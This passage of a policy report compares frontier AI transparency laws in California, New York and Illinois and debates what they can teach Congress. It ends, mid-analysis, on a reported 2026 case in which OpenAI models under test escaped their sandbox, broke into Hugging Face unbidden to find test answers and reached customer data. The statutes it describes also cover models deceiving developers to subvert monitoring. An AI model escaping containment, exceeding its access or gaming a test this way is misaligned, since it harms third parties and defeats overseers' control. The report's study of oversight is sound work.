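# States as laboratories for frontier AI transparency requirements

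## What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. All three require the companies that build these models to publish an account of how they guard against catastrophe and to report certain serious incidents to a state agency. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Many supporters of the state laws see them as a trial run that Congress can learn from before it writes national rules.

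### The laboratory idea

The comparison of states to laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The case concerned a 1925 Oklahoma law that let a state commission refuse a license to any new ice maker if existing plants already met local needs. The majority struck down that rule under the Fourteenth Amendment and held that calling a law experimental could not save it. Brandeis conceded that nobody knew whether such economic controls would work, but he saw it as an advantage of federalism that one willing state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the other states. In that passage he asks judges to leave states free to experiment, but he does not explain how anyone would measure the results or pass them on. The Court never overruled the decision, though according to the Center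 for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, later rulings that recognized broad legislative authority have effectively superseded it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. In August 2024 the legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the work. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described the bill as aiming to stop people from using these models to cause "critical harms", including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and as relying on a form of legal liability for developers. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed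 it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models to regulate. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, so it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing, but he insisted that any such approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

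Newsom then convened experts in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group's final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued that transparency rules could supply evidence that policymakers lacked. Wiener intended his new bill, SB 53, to put the report's recommendations into law. It kept SB 1047's focus on the largest models but dropped most of that bill's other provisions.

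The bill shrank further on its way through the legislature. An analysis written for the last committee hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists what the sponsors gave up to meet the opposition's concerns:

- Independent audits, which an earlier draft would have required from 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue level at which the heavier duties begin rose from $100 million to $500 million a year.
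- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Whistleblower protection no longer extended to contractors.
- Risk assessments of models that a developer uses internally moved out of the public disclosures and into confidential summaries for the state.
- Certain categories of reportable incident now covered only events that actually cause harm.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. According to the analysis, some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

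Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the date it took effect, though the statute does not specify one. SB 53 was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

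### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model.

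The second threshold is based on revenue. A frontier developer counts as *large* if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about their models, report incidents and respect whistleblower protections. Large ones have those duties and nearly all the others.

Most of these duties turn on the phrase "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing one of these things:

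- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

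By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation, but the final law leaves any change to the legislature.

### What developers must publish

The central public document is the safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". Only large frontier developers need one. It has to explain how the company approaches ten topics. Several concern risk assessment: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards based on those assessments, the review of both before the company releases a model or uses it extensively internally, and the role of outside parties in checking them. The framework also has to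 cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts, which someone would need to steal to copy a model), the company's response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The remaining topics are the use of national and international standards, the rules for revising the framework, and the internal governance that ensures people follow it.

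Under SB 53, each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Once it publishes its framework, failing to comply with it violates state law. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

The second public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. Developers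 can meet the requirement by putting this information in a system card or model card, the technical documents that many of them release with a model.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation.

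### What developers must report to the state

Other information goes to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. The statute recognizes four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out of the company, and this results in death or bodily injury.
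2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

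The first three categories require that harm has already happened. Stealing a model's weights, for instance, falls under the first category only if someone is hurt as a result. The fourth requires no injury or damage, but it depends on the setting in which the deception took place and the increase in risk that the deception showed.

A developer must ordinarily report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency. That authority need not be Cal OES. On the form for an ordinary report, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later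 may amend its report. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with less powerful models.

Members of the public can use the same channel, a feature the Office of the Governor of California (2025) advertised when Newsom signed the bill. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it may decide whether to review reports from the public.

Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, including use before release. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. They are confidential, and within Cal OES only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

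The public cannot obtain the incident reports either, because SB 53 exempts them, the internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The statute does not list the internal-use summaries among the documents they may share in this way.

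### Whistleblowers, penalties and annual summaries

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent them from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 does not change.

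Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. In a retaliation lawsuit, if the employee shows that the protected disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

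The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the part on company reports does. Its definition covers all foundation models and includes a theft of weights even if the theft leads only to property damage.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can enforce the publication and reporting duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a forbidden misleading statement, fail to report an incident, or break their own safety framework. The law sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers that do the same.

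From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must give the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, before California had acted, but the law taking effect in January 2027 is largely a different text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to either replace the whole bill with California's law or veto it. Hochul and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a compromise that adopted much of California's text but kept several of New York's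 provisions. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will then pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the agreed changes. Hochul signed the original on December 19, 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026).

Summaries of the RAISE Act from before the amendment therefore describe rules that will never apply. The original bill allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and used computing power to decide which developers counted as large. The amendment cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

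Illinois enacted the third law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to mandate independent third-party audits of frontier developers. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

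All three laws have, in substance, the same definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The table lists the main differences between the enacted texts.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
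| **Coverage** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds; only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at accredited colleges in the state is exempt | Same thresholds |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
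| **Receiving agency** | Cal OES | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| **Audits** | None in SB 53 | None | Annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
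| **State's annual summary** | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | First due by January 1, 2029 |

California's entry in the audit row needs a qualification. In 2026 Newsom also signed SB 813, a separate law that sets up a framework for independent third-party assessments of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. SB 813 does not add an audit duty to the text of SB 53 as signed.

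The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027, including its provisions on transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Only the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start later, in 2028. Illinois also requires large developers to make their risk assessment summaries machine-readable, which neither of the other states does.

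Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state that names the company, its offices, its major owners and its contact people. Developers must also pay a share of the cost of running the program. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if the facts change. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

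New York's law differs from California's in other ways. The New York State Senate (2026) text requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten framework topics, while California requires them to describe only how they approach those topics. The New York text has no whistleblower section. It lets the new office write rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements, while SB 53 mentions regulations by Cal OES only for recognizing federal equivalents. The codified reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), allows the office to share internal-use summaries as well as incident reports with other government bodies. New York's annual report will also be broader than Cal OES's and can include other safety information and recommended changes to the law. Illinois's report will follow the same pattern.

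All three laws allow developers to meet some or all of the state requirements by following comparable federal rules. In California, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then satisfy the state's incident reporting section by following the federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. New York has a similar provision, but a developer that uses it must send the state a copy of each incident report when it files with the federal authorities. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that meets such a rule is in compliance with the whole Illinois act.

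## Three views on what state laws can teach national policy

All three statutes leave room for federal rules that could one day do the same job. People who follow AI policy disagree about how much the states' experience will help Congress write those rules. Some expect the disclosure laws to produce evidence that Congress lacks. Others think states should not experiment with rules for frontier models at all, because companies sell these models nationwide and a large state's rules end up applying to everyone. A third group welcomes the state laws but considers them too weak to yield much information. The camps overlap, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has published both a guide to making California's law work and a history that finds a strong case for federal rules.

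### Disclosure laws as a source of evidence

The case for state disclosure laws begins with the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 experts convened by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers often have to decide before researchers have gathered much evidence. Early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting risks serious harm, and after a sudden jump in capabilities it may be too late for some remedies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), Carnegie's guide to carrying out SB 53, adds that a premature rule can become entrenched.

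In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that lawmakers who lack evidence should favor policies that generate it. They proposed public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting adverse events. Making companies publish documents burdens them less than telling them how to build models, so a mistake does less damage. Each report also brings better information sooner, but the strategy works only if that information arrives before the harm it concerns.

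It also works only if companies know things that governments don't. Bommasani and colleagues have a good case that they do. They separate risks with an established record of harm, such as scams and faked sexual images, from risks for which the evidence was growing but still unclear, such as AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Experts disagreed widely about the second group in June 2025. Some put these risks decades away, and others thought large-scale harm could come within months. The state laws address this second group, and much of what outsiders knew about it came from the companies. OpenAI, for instance, wrote in April 2025 that several of its tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

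OpenAI published that warning before any state required it, so it is unclear how much a legal duty adds. The duty probably matters most when a company would rather not publish. Under SB 53, a large developer that stops publishing risks a civil penalty, whereas before 2026 it risked bad publicity.

There is also some tension within the California Report. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes modeling, simulation and comparison with other industries, as well as records of past harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode. If so, Congress could legislate on what is already known, without waiting for the states. The state laws would then help less with deciding whether to regulate than with details, such as which incidents companies should report and how much a safety framework has to contain.

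Then there is the matter of whether anyone should believe what companies disclose. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" system, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them while public bodies check the claims. The California Report had drawn the need for checking from history: tobacco and oil companies misrepresented critical data just when governments were deciding what to do. (Its authors took care to add that AI companies need not share those motives.)

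So far SB 53 has relied much more on trust than on verification. The law does not require an outside auditor, and Illinois will not require one until 2028. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Singer and colleagues do not deny the gap, and write that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

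They are not detached judges, either. Scott Singer was a lead writer of the California Report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led it. Cuéllar also worked on the 2026 guide and has since joined Anthropic. Another member of the guide's writing group now works at Cal OES. Few people know the law's design better, but someone else should probably evaluate its results.

The most concrete account of how evidence from state laws influences national policy is *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They compared six state bills with a proposal from Anthropic, a set of international company commitments and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All of them included four measures: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

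Caroli and Mehta think the states have already run a useful experiment, in which the strictest bills failed and modest ones that resemble existing company practice became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later bill in the comparison included that requirement. After SB 53 passed, the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly toward its text, possibly because of what they call a "lock-in effect". In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, whose frontier AI section is built around the same core measures.

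However, this experiment tested which provisions can survive industry opposition. The findings are useful to anyone counting votes in Congress, but they don't show whether safety frameworks make models safer or whether incident reports reveal dangers in time. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft five months after SB 53 took effect and almost seven months before Cal OES had to produce a summary of incidents. They could borrow the structure of the state laws but had hardly any results to draw on.

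The agreement among the texts is also weaker support than it looks. Caroli and Mehta attribute it to "coevolution", meaning that the same few companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on all of them. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was both a lead writer of the California Report and a vice chair of the working group on transparency for the EU code. Because the people overlapped, the agreement is closer to a single opinion than to several governments reaching the same answer independently. And if the template has locked in before anyone knows how well it works, lawmakers have run into the risk of acting early.

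### The case for leaving frontier models to Congress

Thierer (2025) made the opposing case in testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress to have federal law displace state regulation of frontier labs and models. He argued that AI development is a national business and that the Constitution makes Congress responsible for interstate commerce. In his view, when California or New York regulates, companies everywhere have to meet the most aggressive standard, so one or two large states set policy for the whole country. By his count, California had almost 50 AI-related measures pending at the time, and New York had more than 130.

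Thierer says the laboratory ideal fails under those conditions. He cites the legal scholar Dan Burk, who made a similar argument about internet rules in 1997: once a strict state's rule binds a company everywhere, no other state can try a lighter one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that a state law is "no longer an experiment" once its effects spread beyond the state.

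This objection to the metaphor is serious because Brandeis praised experiments that a state could try without risk to the rest of the country, and a rule that changes how a company releases its models everywhere does not meet that condition. Such a rule also leaves no comparison group. If every large developer follows California's rules nationwide, nobody can see how the same developers would have behaved without them.

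With a disclosure law, though, some of the spillover into other states is useful. A framework that a company publishes to satisfy California can be read just as easily in Washington or Ohio, so one state's rule can inform the whole country about AI risks even if nobody can isolate the rule's own effect. Thierer's argument is strongest against laws that dictate how companies build or use AI, and much weaker against a duty to publish. His institute would dispute even that. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* warns that state AI rules that seem light-touch can still be a heavy burden.

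In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed how Congress had dealt with earlier technologies and concluded that preempting a single state's aggressive rule makes sense only if the rule is also substantively flawed and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Their clearest example is Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Experts broadly agreed that such food posed no additional risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a far weaker federal standard that replaced it.

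In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins saw no state AI law that met all these conditions. SB 53 has since come closer to setting a national standard, because New York and Illinois followed it. But that also makes it harder to call California an outlier, and many complaints about SB 53 are that it requires too little.

Fu and Phillips-Robins largely agree with Thierer about the market. Developing a large model costs a great deal up front and relatively little for each additional customer, and the product is much the same in every state, so uniform rules suit the business. Fu and Phillips-Robins find the case for federal regulation strongest in model development, and they name transparency as one natural place for Congress to start. They also think state experiments with transparency rules may be valuable in the near term. These positions are compatible because states can learn something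 useful about a subject even if it belongs with Congress in the long run. Phillips-Robins later joined the writing group for *Trust but Verify*.

Thierer's other main argument to the subcommittee was that state officials lack the technical knowledge and classified intelligence relevant to AI safety. He wanted oversight to go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has an advantage here because, according to CSIS, it has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. But companies enter these agreements voluntarily, and Thierer's argument bears more on who should read the reports than on who should require them. SB 53 allows a California official who cannot interpret an incident report to pass it to a federal expert who can.

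The legal scholar Kevin Frazier doubts that states are good at learning from their policies. In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025), he argues that states often lack strong procedures for reviewing old regulations, may not want to amend the ones that disappoint, and collect far less data about a policy than a company can. He thinks competing companies would learn more by trying out different policies. SB 53 partly supports his argument, since it requires a yearly review of its definitions but no evaluation of whether the law works. His alternative also has a weakness, because a company that learns something unflattering from a private experiment has little reason to tell Congress.

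Frazier also raises a legal limit in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*. The Constitution restricts a state's power to regulate beyond its borders, so states may be unable to run some experiments. It is less clear how far this limit applies to SB 53, because many of the leading AI companies are based in California and the state is regulating them within its own borders.

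Some people prefer federal rules to state ones without wanting lighter regulation. Representative Ro Khanna was among the California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, in a letter that called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". He told Mission Local in 2026 that he did not regret it. Khanna wants a federal AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from rewards. He disagrees with Wiener about which government should act. Thierer does too, but he also wants regulators to restrict developers less.

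Congress has not created Khanna's institute, and people who prefer federal rules still have to decide what should happen until those rules exist. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has typically displaced state law only when it had a federal rule to replace it with, and that working out the federal rule often helped show which state powers should be displaced.

### Why states might experiment too little

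Economists have doubted the laboratory idea for reasons unrelated to AI. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) examines innovation by politicians who want to keep their jobs. Officials who try a new policy do the work of designing it and take the blame if it fails. If it succeeds, other states can copy it with far less effort. Each state therefore has a reason to free-ride by letting another go first, and the country gets fewer experiments than it could use.

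Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, built a model in which free-riding can have the opposite effect. When there are many policies to try, a local government learns more from trying a new one than from repeating its neighbor's, because it can watch the neighbor's trial. Local governments may therefore try several policies, while the central government in the model can consider only one experiment at a time. That assumption favors the states, since national governments do run different policies in different regions. For frontier models, however, regional trials would be less useful, because a developer's safety practices do not vary much between states.

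The three AI laws seem to fit Rose-Ackerman's account better than Strumpf's. California went first, and New York then replaced much of its own text with California's. The main exception is the audit requirement that Illinois added, which officials in the other two states can observe with little risk to themselves.

States regularly pass new kinds of law despite the incentive to free-ride. Tyler and Gerken (2021) argue in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* that this happens because interest groups, activists and funders do most of the work of enacting new policies and give elected officials reasons to support them. After Republicans won full control of Iowa's state government in 2016, for example, the state passed a law on public-sector unions that drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that promotes model bills. Such networks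 push their policies wherever they have political leverage. They have no special interest in whether a policy suits a particular state or in setting up a fair comparison between states.

Caroli and Mehta's history of the frontier AI bills describes a similar pattern. Important state lawmakers coordinated their efforts, and many of the same civil society groups worked on the state bills and the EU code, some with money from the same philanthropic funders. These connections are a good reason not to treat the spread of a policy as proof that it works. But even if a reporting duty began as an advocacy campaign, the reports it produces are still worth examining, and their value depends on what companies have to include.

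### The case that the laws are too weak

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* in November 2025. It welcomed the law as a first step toward transparency and then listed four gaps:

- Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.
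- The law sets no minimum for those commitments. A company could publish a framework that amounts to an admission that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, and it can drop a promise by publishing a new version.
- No agency can adjust the rules as the technology changes. California's legislature can amend a law fairly quickly, but Congress may take years.
- The government gains no emergency powers. A company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

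Most of these complaints are about how well the laws protect people, rather than how much evidence they produce. Congress could learn a lot from a law that protects people badly. For example, a company's frank admission that it does nothing about catastrophic risk would be alarming but very informative. The lack of verification does weaken the evidence, because it makes companies' disclosures harder to believe. The lack of minimum standards may weaken it too, if it lets companies write frameworks so vague that nobody can tell whether they followed them.

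By the summer of 2026 the group had more evidence to cite. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of having weakened or circumvented its own safety commitments over the previous two years. The group wants mandatory federal standards, independent checks and a clear procedure for stopping a dangerous deployment, and it opposes preempting any state frontier law until Congress provides them. A supporter of disclosure could find some encouragement in the same history, because an abandoned promise is much easier to notice if the company had to write it down.

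Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI, a legal research institute, address the learning problem more directly in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They wrote it after OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Their first complaint is that reports would come too late. If companies report only events that have caused massive damage or loss of life, officials will already know about them. The one category of incident that requires no harm depends on judgments about deception and increased risk, which often nobody can make without the details a report is supposed to supply.

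They would instead ask which information is most likely to change how the government or the public understands risk. That could include unexpected behavior, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, even if nobody was hurt.

Broader reporting requirements would bring in more trivial reports, and a state office with few specialists could miss the serious cases among them. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Arnold and Llerena anticipate some of this problem. They would let companies combine less urgent events in periodic reports and send only a brief notice while still dealing with an emergency, and they would give an agency authority to refine the categories. Much would then depend on that agency, because "likely to change our understanding," though a sensible aim, is very loose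 as a legal test.

Their second complaint is that reports contain too little information. Beyond the basic facts on California's form, policymakers would want to know how hard the barriers were to break, what instructions and incentives the models had, how quickly the company noticed, and whether earlier incidents had given a warning. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers so they can ask for these details. California already has another route to some extent, since Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in even though Cal OES said it fell below the reporting threshold. But an investigation after a public scandal is a slow way to gather routine evidence, and it depends on someone having disclosed the event.

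They also find it confusing that some state laws limit the sharing of internal-use assessments. Developers usually run their most capable models inside the company before anyone else sees them, and the federal government handles national security, so these may be the documents that federal officials most need. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, and companies may write more candidly under it, but New York's law shows that a state can keep the documents from the public and still let its office share them with other governments. If a law sets no minimum for assessments and requires a company to report only the results of those it chooses to carry out, the company also has an incentive to test less, because it can then avoid reporting bad results.

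Policymakers might have learned more from a tougher law. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that work on mandatory audits could have started earlier. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and CSIS found that controversial provisions kept dropping out of later bills. In California, at least, the realistic alternative to a weak law may have been no law. Illinois complicates this defense of a weak law, because its legislators passed an audit requirement less than a year after SB 53.

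John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), is closer to those who value disclosure laws in their own right. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That argument favors disclosure over detailed rules, but it supports a federal disclosure law as much as state ones. Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the same institute, told Reason that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would likely become the de facto national standard.

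One can also prefer a federal framework and still think the state laws are worth defending. In *Congress Should Do Something*, another LawAI commentary, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges the draft harmful on balance as written because it would preempt so many state AI laws.

### Five questions of fact

The camps disagree partly about values, such as how much uniformity is worth compared with local choice, and reporting will not settle that part of the dispute. They also make different assumptions about five factual questions.

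1. Do developers have to report the events that matter? Supporters of SB 53 expect incident reports to inform future policy, while Arnold and Llerena expect most important incidents to fall outside the legal definition. The incidents that became public in 2026 by other routes offer a check.
2. Are the disclosures reliable? If frameworks are specific and companies follow them, the lack of audits matters less than Americans for Responsible Innovation fears. If they are vague, or companies rewrite them whenever they become inconvenient, then Congress will learn mainly what companies want it to believe.
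3. Can anyone compare the states? Thierer's argument implies that companies will follow the strictest rule everywhere and erase the differences. The legislators' habit of copying one another leaves few differences to begin with, although Illinois's audits and New York's shorter reporting deadline might provide some.
4. Did earlier state laws inform national ones? It is not enough that Congress acted after the states did. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule, and that can happen without anyone in Washington studying the states' results.
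5. Will Congress receive the results and use them? Anyone in Congress can read a published framework today. Incident reports reach Washington only if state officials choose to share them. The public summaries will arrive between 2027 and 2029, so a federal law that displaced the state reporting rules before then could end the trial before most of its results came in.

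## Whether incident reporting captures the incidents that matter

In July 2026, half a year after SB 53 took effect, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The break-in is the best test so far of whether the law makes companies report the events that matter, because so much about it became known through channels other than the law's incident reporting.

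On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. On July 21, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment with no intended route to the internet. The models escaped and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack another company. In a statement relayed in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the models had reached five customer datasets.

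### Applying the four categories

All three states define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena applied these categories to the break-in and concluded that the company arguably had no duty to report it.

The category for stolen or altered model weights does not fit, because the models were the intruders here, not the thing stolen.

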